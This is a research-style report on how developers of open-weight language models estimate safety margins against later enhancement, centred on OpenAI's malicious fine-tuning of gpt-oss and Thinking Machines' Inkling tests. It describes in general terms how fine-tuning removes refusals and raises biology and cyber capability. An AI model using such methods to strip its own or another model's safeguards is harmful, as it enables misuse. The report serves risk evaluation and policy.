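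Progress may also be uneven. If step-by-step reasoning gave a gain of about ninefold, the higher of the two estimates for it, that technique alone would have exceeded a sixfold margin as soon as people learned of it.

For a hosted model, the margin only has to last until the next test. Microsoft's framework, for example, commits the company to re-evaluating models at least every six months to check for progress in fine-tuning and tools. At the rates of 3 and 6 times a year, effective compute grows by factors of 1.7 and 2.4 in six months, and 27 and 216 in three years.

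### Choosing how long it has to last

If a model keeps gaining capability every year, any safety margin eventually runs out, unless there is a limit to how much a given set of weights can improve and the margin exceeds it. Heim and Koessler expect such a limit, but nobody has located one. A modifier who keeps adding compute, as Cursor did, can also go beyond what the original weights contained.

A developer therefore has to say how long the margin should last and why. It could last until people can get an equally capable model elsewhere. After that, someone who wants the dangerous ability doesn't need the published weights, so the release adds little to the danger. Choosing this end point means forecasting what other developers will publish.

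The margin could instead hold until defences have adapted enough to raise the threshold. Heim and Koessler list factors that change how much harm a given capability can do, including the number and skill of malicious users and the ability of institutions to cope with attacks. If defences don't improve, the danger remains even when many other models have the same ability. A developer may need different dates for different dangers, since companies can patch a software flaw faster than governments can set up screening for DNA orders.

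In the worked example, the margin lasts about 20 months at a rate of 3 times a year. That is enough if the developer expects equally capable open models within 12 months. If defenders need 36 months, the margin is 16 months too short, and the developer would have to wait, enlarge the margin or find evidence that the rate is lower.

The horizon also depends on who the developer expects to modify the model. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, a modification that costs $1 million today would cost about $500,000 in two years and $100,000 in seven, even if nobody invented a better method. By 2033, a small group might be able to afford a dangerous modification that only a large company could afford in 2026.

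A useful statement of a margin would therefore name a danger, a budget and a date. For example, a developer might say it expects that nobody with less than $10 million of compute will bring the model up to its biological threshold before the end of 2028. Other people could test the published weights each year to see whether the forecast was holding, whereas they would have nothing to check if the developer said only that the model was safely below the threshold.

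### What developers have put in writing

Anthropic's policy has changed most visibly. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the original structure, in which Anthropic defined capability levels, attached required safeguards to each, and committed to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. A margin fits easily into this structure because there is a fixed level to measure from and a set response to crossing it.

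Version 1.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in September 2023, mentioned a quantitative safety buffer, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI's review of twelve companies' policies. SaferAI marked down version 2.2, from May 2025, because its procedure was less detailed. A version of the policy that predates the 2026 rewrite allowed Anthropic to deploy a model whose capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the policy's thresholds. This is still a margin, but outsiders can't calculate whether a particular model meets it.

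*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (Anthropic, 2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It relies mainly on a Frontier Safety Roadmap and a series of Risk Reports, provides for outside review, and covers the old safety levels in an appendix. Anthropic then revised the policy four more times. The latest revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July and was the ninth version in under three years. Anthropic does not publish the weights of its Claude models. If it had published some under version 1.0, they would still be in circulation after several changes to the company's rules about margins.

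People outside a company cannot work out how large its safety margin needs to be unless it states how often it tests its models. SaferAI found that the first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set a timetable for evaluations, but that a later version promised only "regular" ones. Naver, a South Korean company, commits to evaluating every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold. Under the second trigger alone, a model could pass both the warning level and the threshold between two tests if the threshold were less than six times the warning level.

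OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Meta's Frontier AI Framework both set capability tiers that require stronger responses. OpenAI has put numbers on at least one threshold, a level of AI self-improvement that produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months in a row. A developer could set a warning level below that, for example at half the 2024 time.

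Meta describes its thresholds through scenarios, such as the automated, end-to-end takeover of a well-protected corporate network. Its example of an ability that would enable this is "reliably" completing complex hacking exercises at a professional's level. A model that completes them one time in ten does not meet that description, although it might with better scaffolding or repeated attempts. To have a margin, Meta would need a second, lower description that triggers action earlier.

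Many companies use vague thresholds such as "meaningful uplift" without explaining how much uplift is meaningful, and eight of the twelve scored 10% or less for stating their thresholds in numbers. Companies can also remove thresholds, as xAI did in August 2025 when it left the specific limits from its published draft framework out of the final version. Grok 4, released the month before, exceeded the draft's limits on cyber evaluations.

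### How SaferAI rated the policies on later gains

One of the 65 criteria on which SaferAI scored each policy covers safety margins. For full marks, a company must explain how it includes post-training enhancements in its capability measurements, state the size of the margin it keeps for later enhancements, or both. It must also justify the margin with forecasts that account for how fast earlier enhancements improved. SaferAI adds that the margin should depend on the type of model, because users of reasoning models can often raise performance just by using more computation on each question.

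The table shows the scores on this criterion beside two related ones. One is whether testers try as hard as a likely attacker would to draw out the model's abilities, and the other is how often the company repeats its tests.

| Company | Effort to match attackers | Frequency of tests | Later enhancements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 75% | 100% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 90% | 0% | 25% |
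| Meta | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 50% | 10% | 25% |
| NVIDIA | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| G42 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Naver | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| Magic | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Amazon | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On SaferAI's scale, 50% means a company has a structured approach with important gaps, 25% means limited information, and 0% means the policy does not mention the topic. Anthropic earned its score by accounting for widely accessible enhancements when it assesses a model, and Microsoft earned its score by promising to retest every six months. Both practices deal mainly with methods that already exist at the time of testing. OpenAI has the highest score for drawing out a model's current abilities but only 25% for allowing for later ones. Companies have evidently found it easier to write rules for the elicitation gap than for the future-methods gap.

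The overall ratings are weak evidence about margins. When SaferAI's weights are multiplied together, the criterion on later enhancements makes up 0.75% of a company's total score, so a company could get a high rating without mentioning later enhancements.

SaferAI scored companies on their written commitments, and a company may do more than it promises. OpenAI received 25% although it had tested gpt-oss before release by training it for harmful tasks. The scores also involve judgement. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its safety policy, because version 3.0 appeared after the assessment closed.

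The ratings leave out many of the companies that publish the most capable open weights. At the time of the assessment, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and MiniMax had not published the frameworks they promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Alibaba and DeepSeek had made no such promise and had not published frameworks either, though DeepSeek has since set out conditions for releasing its weights. These five unrated companies therefore had no framework that could include an account of later enhancements, and six of the twelve rated companies gave no such account.

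### Arbitrary numbers and useful models

The exact size of a margin is a judgement, and any particular number can be criticised as arbitrary. Heim and Koessler say "an order of magnitude or so", and the evidence would not rule out a factor of 5 or 30. But a developer who publishes without a stated margin has in effect chosen zero, which has the least support given how much people have already improved models after training.

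The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that margins keep useful models from people who would benefit from them. The three-year margin of 135 calculated above equals about three and a half years of growth in training compute. A developer who applied it strictly could publish only models far less capable than the threshold allows. People who need to modify a model for research or defence would have to work with those, even though many of the models held back would never have become dangerous.

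Developers can reduce this burden by using the warning level to trigger further testing. Heim and Koessler argue that regulators should attach light requirements to crude measures and reserve burdensome, decisive ones for more precise measures. Similarly, a developer whose model reaches the warning level could test it more thoroughly, including after deliberate modification, before deciding whether to publish it. If those tests cover the known methods, the factor of 5 is no longer needed and the three-year margin falls from 135 to 27. That is still large, and reducing it further would require either a shorter horizon or evidence that fixed weights improve by less than a factor of 3 per year.

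Nobody can withdraw published weights, so releasing too early is harder to correct than waiting too long. This favours some safety margin, but not an unlimited one, because a model held back for three years may be of little use when it is released.

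## OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning study of gpt-oss

A developer can enhance a model before release and test the result, which replaces part of the safety margin with a measurement. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two gpt-oss models. Eric Wallace and four OpenAI colleagues trained copies of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, a procedure they named malicious fine-tuning (MFT). OpenAI published the study on 5 August 2025, the day it released the weights, and the paper later appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026.

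On most tests the fine-tuned model scored no higher than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its threshold for dangerous capability. OpenAI concluded that an attacker could not bring gpt-oss up to that threshold. The conclusion depends on how close o3 was to the threshold and on whether attackers would have better methods than OpenAI's researchers.

Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the published version refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues objected that such tests don't cover the versions an attacker would build. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), released with the models, repeats the company's view that testing should cover a reasonable range of ways an attacker could modify a model. Tse and colleagues have since called worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step for any open-weight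 release.

### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialist data, and a large computing budget, for example seven figures in US dollars. This attacker can do a lot of further training but can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. Anyone who could would have little need for the published weights.

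OpenAI says training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 processors. At $3 an hour, the upper end of the rental cost in PostTrainBench, this comes to about $6.3 million. A seven-figure budget would therefore pay for anywhere from about a sixth of that computation to more than all of it. An attacker with that budget is much better funded than most people who modify models, although Cursor later used about three times the original compute to extend Kimi K2.5. The seven-figure budget is an assumption about the attacker. OpenAI left estimates of what the fine-tuning would cost for later work.

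OpenAI simulated an attacker by fine-tuning gpt-oss with the same reinforcement learning system that it uses for its reasoning models. Few outsiders had anything comparable in 2025, so in this respect the test was probably harsher than a real attack would have been. OpenAI did not expect fine-tuning to change the model's general ability dramatically, because gpt-oss had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning before release. It looked for narrower gains in dangerous fields.

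OpenAI also tracks AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research, but left it out of the fine-tuning experiments. The company judged that gpt-oss was far from the self-improvement threshold and that a little more training would not bring it much closer, because the original training had already included many software and research tasks.

### What OpenAI means by "High"

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, a model reaches the High threshold if its capabilities "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". In biology, this means giving a novice meaningful help, not otherwise available to them, towards creating a known biological threat. For AI self-improvement, it means the equivalent of giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024.

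No benchmark directly measures whether a novice could make a biological weapon, so OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3 on proxy tests, most of which are harmless tasks that require some of the same skills. If o3 is below OpenAI's High capability threshold and the fine-tuned gpt-oss is no better than o3, then it is below High too. This reasoning holds as long as the tests capture the skills that matter for the threshold.

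The argument leaves much less room for error in biology than in cybersecurity. METR (2025), which reviewed OpenAI's method, describes o3 as close to the High threshold. In biology, o3 had already passed the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four tests. In July 2025, shortly before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI began treating ChatGPT agent, another of its closed systems, as High in biology. In cybersecurity, OpenAI considered even its most capable released models well below the threshold.

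### How OpenAI modified the model

OpenAI first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero while preserving its scores on general tests such as GPQA. The published model scored zero on a set of long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer.

OpenAI then trained a separate copy for each field. It trained the biology copy to answer specialist questions while searching the web, because browsing had raised earlier models' scores on biological risk tests. Early experiments showed that gpt-oss was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so OpenAI added training on that skill.

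For cybersecurity, the model worked on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, using a command line, standard security software and a web browser. Solutions to many of the challenges are online, so OpenAI blocked the websites that carried them and any page containing the answer. It kept the professional-level challenges out of training and used them for the final test.

OpenAI described all of this only in general terms and did not release the fine-tuned models, to avoid helping the kind of attackers it was imitating.

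### Results in biology

OpenAI ran four biology tests of its own. The table compares the fine-tuned gpt-oss with PhD-level experts, o3 and three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking).

| Test | Task | Compared with experts | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on practical knowledge that specialists rarely write down | Below 80% | One point higher | About the same as Kimi K2 |
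| ProtocolQA | Find the mistake in a published laboratory procedure | Below 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Above 20% | Lower | No clear difference |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find the mistake in a procedure that is not available online | Below 36.4% | Lower | Clearly better than all three |

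The fine-tuned model could answer written questions about dangerous biology at length, but it was worse than good experts at working out why a laboratory procedure had failed. A novice would need help with both. The one-point lead over o3 should carry little weight, because OpenAI ran the study on a near-final version of gpt-oss, and when it tested the release version for the model card, o3 scored higher on that test too.

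SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran four further tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio to include, but OpenAI later ran its own comparisons and found both competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss.

OpenAI did not fine-tune the other open-weight models or give them the same tools as gpt-oss, so it underestimated what an attacker could do with them. It tried to allow for this by also testing Perplexity Deep Research, a search product that apparently runs on a version of DeepSeek R1. The unequal treatment makes gpt-oss look like a bigger advance over the other models than it was. OpenAI concluded that the release would add little to what people could already download, and this conclusion is more credible because the error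 biased the comparison against it.

OpenAI tried extra computation at the time of use, through majority voting on the tacit knowledge test, but scores did not rise as the number of votes increased.

### Results in cybersecurity

Fine-tuning raised gpt-oss's score on professional capture-the-flag challenges slightly, by less than the measurement uncertainty. OpenAI reports that the fine-tuned model scored three percentage points below o3 on this test, which counts a challenge as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeds.

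The harder test used five cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where an attacker must carry out several steps in the right order. OpenAI rated four easy and one medium, and expected a cybersecurity professional could solve all five. No model solved any of them without hints. The paper reports some success with hints, while the model card reports none.

OpenAI then tried other ways to raise the scores:

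- It trained gpt-oss to imitate successful attempts by a precursor of o3, including versions that gpt-oss had first reworded.
- It had the model propose several next steps at each point and choose the best.
- It allowed the model more attempts at each challenge.

None of these added more than four percentage points or would have brought gpt-oss level with o3.

The last of them needs more explanation, since a real attacker can keep trying until something works. OpenAI fitted this curve to its results:

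$$\text{share solved after } k \text{ attempts} = 1 - (1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}$$

Here *p* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and *α* describes how much attempts resemble each other. If *α* is 1, the attempts are independent. If it is below 1, the model tends to repeat its mistakes, so each further attempt adds less. In an invented example where *p* is 5%, a 75% chance of at least one success takes 28 attempts if they are independent and 731 if *α* is 0.5.

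OpenAI estimated by extrapolation that the model would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional challenges, and a small change in *α* would change that estimate a lot. Someone searching open-source code for flaws on their own computers can run hundreds of attempts unnoticed, but someone attacking a live system would probably set off alarms long before the 367th.

### Why biology improved and cybersecurity did not

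Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and from better use of the browser. Neither helped in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss never refused a request in those tests. Even after training, the model did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time.

Much of the improvement in biology therefore came from knowledge that gpt-oss already had but was trained to withhold. A developer could measure a large part of this gain with little effort by testing a version without refusals before doing any specialist training.

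According to OpenAI, the model failed cybersecurity challenges mostly for reasons that weren't specific to cybersecurity. It misjudged time limits, wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, and abandoned promising approaches too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work with tools over many steps, so it was not surprised that training on 264 more challenges made little difference.

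This explanation is plausible, but it makes the flat scores less reassuring, because later training and scaffolding tend to improve general tool use. Cursor's Composer 2, for example, improved on Kimi K2.5 in command-line work, though Cursor had a much larger budget. An attacker might get further with gpt-oss by improving its general competence than by training it on security puzzles, and OpenAI did not test that.

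Other researchers have had more success with security training on a weaker model. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on recorded solution attempts raised Qwen3-32B's success rate by an average of 11.4 percentage points across three sets of capture-the-flag challenges. The original model had solved only about 5% of the tasks in two of those sets, so it had a lot of room to improve, whereas gpt-oss started from a much stronger position. In the same experiments, models trained for complex software engineering did poorly on the security tasks, which suggests that an attacker would need both kinds of training.

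### Whether removing biology data helped

Before training gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out some data about hazardous biology and cut several other biology datasets roughly in half. OpenAI wanted to know whether this had weakened the model, and therefore whether an attacker could make gpt-oss more dangerous by training it on the removed data.

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with its closed model o4-mini, which performs about as well on general benchmarks but did not have its biology data cut in the same way. OpenAI removed o4-mini's refusals with the same training material it had used on gpt-oss. If the missing data mattered, o4-mini should have done better on biology, but the two models scored about the same.

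OpenAI concluded that reducing the biology data had not made the model noticeably safer, and that an attacker might not gain much, at least quickly, by training gpt-oss on more biology text.

The second conclusion is weaker. The comparison covers datasets that OpenAI halved, so it gives little evidence about documents that the hazard filter removed completely. The two models also differ in other ways, any of which could have hidden an effect. OpenAI says that additional pre-training, for example on the documents it filtered out, might add more than its own method did, because many harmful abilities depend on combining knowledge rather than on reasoning. Cursor's results suggest something similar for coding, where continued pre-training made later reinforcement learning more productive. OpenAI did not try additional pre-training on gpt-oss, so its worst-case estimate omits a known method.

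### Other ways the estimate could be too low

OpenAI acknowledged that its training data was small and incomplete. The data included many cryptography puzzles, for instance, but no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws. The scaffolding was also simple, giving the model only a browser or a command line, although other researchers had already done better with more elaborate set-ups. Specialised security software or combinations of several models might also have raised the scores. All of these methods existed in 2025, so they belong to the untried-methods gap.

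The comparisons are also noisy. Some scores are uncertain by several percentage points, particularly in cybersecurity, and the ranking of models changes from test to test. The benchmarks also don't measure practical matters such as a model's running cost or how often it hallucinates.

These weaknesses don't undermine OpenAI's claim that gpt-oss adds little to what is already available, if better scaffolding would raise every open model's capabilities by a similar amount. But they do weaken its claim that gpt-oss can't reach High, because that threshold is fixed. OpenAI similarly says in the model card that the cybersecurity scores are probably lower bounds, because better scaffolding or elicitation could raise them substantially.

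The paper's August 2025 abstract said the results had contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. The ICLR 2026 abstract says instead that the results led OpenAI's researchers to believe the net new harm from the release was limited.

### METR's review

Before release, OpenAI asked for outside reviews of the method from METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. They saw an early draft of the paper, details of the training data and results from a trial run on o4-mini. METR published an account of its review in October 2025.

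METR made 17 recommendations and marked six of them as high-urgency. It understood OpenAI to have implemented eight of the 17 and partly addressed one more. OpenAI took up five of METR's seven recommendations on improving elicitation but only two of its six on adding tests. OpenAI reports that it acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations from all three reviewers, including nine of the 12 marked as urgent.

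The review improved the study. METR asked for further checks on ProtocolQA, which tests whether models can find mistakes in published laboratory procedures. An earlier version of the test had overstated how well models performed, so OpenAI corrected it and retested every model. At METR's request, OpenAI also added training material closer to the test, reported refusals separately from failures, and showed how scores changed with more attempts.

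METR concentrated on ProtocolQA because it was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3 had not passed the expert baseline. If a model had to pass all four to reach High, the outcome would depend on ProtocolQA. If three were enough, o3 would already have been over the threshold, and the comparison between gpt-oss and o3 would not have been reassuring.

Outsiders can't tell which rule applies, because OpenAI has not published its criteria. It told METR that it decides through a holistic process that considers test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again after publication, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it registered them. METR counts clarifying the criteria as its one urgent recommendation that OpenAI only partly addressed.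 METR asked whether the criteria were clear and did not assess whether they were right.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed its account before publication. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper, which METR says did not change its conclusions. Recommendations were limited to what OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days, which favours small improvements to an existing test over slower work such as building more realistic cyber ranges. METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights.

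The review's scope also excluded one way gpt-oss could become more dangerous. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining for legitimate purposes and then publishes the improved weights. An attacker could then start from a much more capable model without paying for the retraining. OpenAI's threat model covers the attacker's own budget but not what a better-funded company might do first. Cursor's work on Kimi K2.5 shows that companies have commercial reasons to retrain open models on a large scale, and a biology company might have similar reasons.

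### What the study assumes about future methods

OpenAI's "worst-case" estimate covers only the methods its researchers tried in mid-2025. The study includes no forecast of gains from later techniques and no stated margin for them. Any remaining protection comes from the gap between the fine-tuned model's capabilities and the High threshold.

The fine-tuned gpt-oss was probably far below OpenAI's High threshold in cybersecurity, since no model could complete a cyber range unaided. It was nearer the threshold in biology, where it came close to o3, which was itself close to High. OpenAI has not published the criteria, so nobody outside the company can calculate how many years of new methods it would take to reach High. Even a modest improvement in troubleshooting laboratory work could matter, because weakness in that skill was holding the fine-tuned model back.

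The assumed budget also becomes less restrictive as computation gets cheaper. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) illustrates the problem with fixed budgets in a related setting. It tested defences against harmful fine-tuning, tracking both harmfulness and capability as the attack continued, and concluded that resisting one fixed amount of training is not lasting protection. The developer has to commit before release, while the attacker can inspect the weights and then choose a larger budget. The paper concerns safeguards rather than dangerous skills, and OpenAI's assumed attacker is generously funded, but any test with a fixed budget has this limitation.

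OpenAI warned that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach its High capability threshold, and that developers would need new ways to prevent harmful fine-tuning as well as stronger defences in society. It also warned that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could together take open models past that threshold.

### Evidence since the release

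No outside group seems to have published a replication of the biology or cybersecurity fine-tuning on gpt-oss-120b, so there is no direct evidence on whether OpenAI's estimated upper limit on the model's capabilities has held. OpenAI kept the fine-tuned versions private, so checking would require redoing the training, which could cost millions of dollars at the scale OpenAI assumed for an attacker.

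CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* describes an evaluation by CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, that compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, including gpt-oss, on 19 benchmarks. Such a comparison can show how gpt-oss ranks against other models, but not how much further training could increase its capabilities.

Other open models have become better at cyberattacks since OpenAI's 2025 study, in which every model tested failed OpenAI's cyber ranges without hints. In 2026, the open-weight model Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a network, though TechInformed notes that the network had a deliberately built route for the attacker, no defenders and no penalty for commands that would have raised alarms. The evaluators, quoted in The Decoder, concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks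 on its own if someone gave it initial access. It did not manage a full exploit on any of 41 harder tasks, while the leading American models managed about 20.

Kimi K3 is a different model and was tested on a different simulated network, so its success doesn't show that anyone could bring gpt-oss to the same level. But attackers now have a stronger open model to start from, and people who modify gpt-oss can train it on that model's outputs. When OpenAI tried training gpt-oss on examples from the precursor of o3, it saw no improvement. Anyone with the published weights and enough computing power could test whether a better teacher model would change that.

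## How other open-weight models were tested for later enhancement

Few developers have tested an open-weight model the way OpenAI tested gpt-oss. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposes four approaches to evaluating such models and reviews 37 model families from 2025 to April 2026 against them. One family met all four, and most met none.

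Since that review, Thinking Machines has reported a worst-case study of its two Inkling models. Other developers have tried to remove a dangerous ability before publishing the weights, so it matters how much additional training would bring it back.

### How common the tests are

RAND, an American research organisation, published the review in May 2026. Paskov and colleagues argue that existing evaluation practices suit closed models and miss risks specific to open ones. For example, someone testing a closed model can count on the company's filters and account checks, because these will still be in place when the public uses the model. Making the same assumption about an open-weight model would lead the tester to underestimate its risks. The four "proportional evaluation" approaches are meant to correct this.

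The one family that met all four is probably gpt-oss, since Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. Inkling came out after the review's cut-off. Stephen Casper worked on both papers, so they aren't fully independent.

Developers of the other 36 families may still have done some of this testing. If most families met none of the approaches, at least 19 fall in that group, which leaves up to 17 that could have met between one and three. Developers may also have run tests that they didn't disclose, which outsiders can't count. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, looked at 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies, which publish many of the strongest open models, and found published safety test results for only 3.6% of the models, or about 31.

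These figures understate the agreement on the principle. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model must include the harm the model could do after malicious fine-tuning.

A realistic test of an open-weight model should include further training, not just good prompts and many attempts. Most malicious users aren't experts in building language models, but one expert can post a modified model for everyone else to download. The expertise needed is also falling. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* points out that fine-tuning a biology model used to take time, skill and experience in computational biology, and that AI coding assistants now lower that requirement. The agents in PostTrainBench fine-tuned small models without human help, on about $30 of rented computing.

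Cost is less of an excuse for the developer than for most attackers, because a company that has just trained a large model already has the hardware, the training software and people who know how to use them.

### Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling

Thinking Machines released Inkling on 15 July 2026 and Inkling-Small on 30 July. Inkling has 975 billion parameters and accepts text, images and audio. The company says it isn't the strongest model available, open or closed, but presents it as a good base for customisation, including through Tinker, the company's fine-tuning service. Because the company expects people to modify Inkling, testing only the unmodified version would miss part of its likely use.

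In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Thinking Machines describes three kinds of testing. Its internal tests covered:

- dangerous knowledge in chemistry, biology, radiological and nuclear matters and cybersecurity, and whether the models could apply it in realistic settings
- broader misuse, including tasks in which the model uses tools
- harmful and harmless versions of similar requests, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio.

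On all of these, both models scored about the same as other open-weight models.

Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release. Scale AI looked for violations of the developer's rules on model behaviour, and Handshake AI covered vulnerable users, such as people at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear fields. Apollo Research tested for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested. FAR.AI's work is the most relevant to later enhancement.

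The third kind of testing was a fine-tuning study to find the models' worst-case capabilities. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) says the company used "refusal-suppressed variants" to estimate what Inkling could do in these dangerous fields without its safeguards. The company concluded that Inkling posed no risk of material uplift beyond what other open-weight models already offered. Its *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) reports the same procedure and conclusion for the smaller model.

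Neither model card gives the variants' scores, the amount of further training or the names of the models used for comparison in these fields. OpenAI published all its main comparisons for gpt-oss, including the attempts that failed to raise its scores.

Anyone estimating Inkling's enhancement allowance would need to know how far the fine-tuning went beyond suppressing refusals, and that detail is missing. Suppressing refusals is only the easiest enhancement. It accounted for much of gpt-oss's gain in biology, but Cursor's gains on Kimi K2.5 came from a great deal of additional training, and a copy with only its refusals suppressed would not show them.

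Thinking Machines considered whether Inkling's customisability, image and audio capabilities, or accessibility could make harmful abilities easier to use. Inkling-Small is an example of why accessibility deserves its own assessment. The table compares the two models using figures from their model cards.

| | Inkling | Inkling-Small |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 975 billion | 276 billion |
| Graphics memory needed for the compressed version | 600 GB | 180 GB |
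| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 63.8% | 64.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 77.6% | 80.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 87.2% | 89.5% |
| SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) | 43.9% | 20.6% |

The smaller model is at least as good as Inkling at programming and scientific reasoning but recalls far fewer facts. Within about two weeks, the hardware needed to run a model with Inkling's programming skill had fallen by more than two-thirds. An attacker who mainly needs skill could start from the smaller model, while one who needs rare knowledge would do better with Inkling or would have to supply the knowledge some other way.

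### What refusal scores leave out

Developers more often report how a model responds to harmful requests in its published form. Inkling's card gives such scores for several open-weight models. FORTRESS includes adversarial prompts seeking harmful help, and StrongREJECT tests whether a model complies with forbidden requests. A higher score on either test means the model resisted more. The last column gives a measure of ability from the same card.

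| Model | FORTRESS, adversarial prompts | StrongREJECT | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling (Thinking Machines) | 78.0% | 98.6% | 63.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) | 77.6% | 98.7% | 56.4% |
| GLM 5.2 (Z.ai) | 71.3% | 98.5% | 82.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 65.6% | 99.8% | 71.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | 54.1% | 99.5% | 51.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.0% | 98.6% | 64.0% |

All six models look almost equally safe on StrongREJECT, but their FORTRESS scores range from 36% to 78%. Both tests measure only how hard it is to misuse an unmodified model. Once someone trains the refusals away, these differences stop mattering, and the remaining risk depends on what each model can do. GLM 5.2 refuses nearly as often as Nemotron 3 Ultra but scores 26 points higher on command-line tasks. A developer who relied on refusal scores would therefore assign them similar risk, although a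 copy of GLM without refusals would be much more useful to an attacker who needs command-line skills.

### How developers have prepared for modification

The table sets the two worst-case studies beside other approaches.

| Release | What the developer did about later modification |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | Trained copies to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and published scores |
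| Inkling and Inkling-Small (Thinking Machines) | Tested copies with refusals suppressed, ran a fine-tuning study, and published a conclusion |
| Evo 2, a biology model trained on genetic sequences | Left viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes out of the training data |
| Recent models from Alibaba and Tencent | Reduced the models' ability to help with cyberattacks |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google), Llama 4 Maverick (Meta), Grok 1 (xAI) | Released the weights without tamper-resistant safeguards |

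The last row comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025), part of the non-profit's assessment of AI companies. A tamper-resistant safeguard is one that keeps working after someone trains the model further. The indicator doesn't cover testing, so it doesn't show whether these companies also tested modified versions internally. A developer can run a worst-case test without building such a safeguard, as OpenAI did when it removed gpt-oss's refusals.

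### Removing an ability before release

A developer who removes a dangerous ability lowers *C*, the measured capability in the release inequality, but may then need a larger allowance *A*. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model would score 50 on a biology test with unfiltered training data, and that the threshold is 45. With the relevant data removed, the model scores 20. Adding an ordinary allowance of 10 points gives 30, which looks safe because it is below the threshold.

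But a model of that size is known to be able to gain the missing 30 points, because the unfiltered version would have had them. An attacker who can find the removed material doesn't need a new technique to recover those points. The developer therefore has to estimate how much training it would take to get from 20 to 45, and whether any likely attacker could afford it.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested whether adversarial fine-tuning could restore knowledge that had been filtered out of a model's training data. The removed text covered dual-use biology, meaning biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on general tests but poorly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, roughly the text of 2,500 books, whereas people could undo earlier safeguards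 within several hundred steps.

Casper and colleagues note that filtering also took less than 1% as much computation as training the model, though it removed many harmless documents. *The Singapore Consensus* cites a more than tenfold improvement over methods that developers apply after pre-training. This is probably because those methods suppress knowledge the model still has, while filtering keeps the model from learning it.

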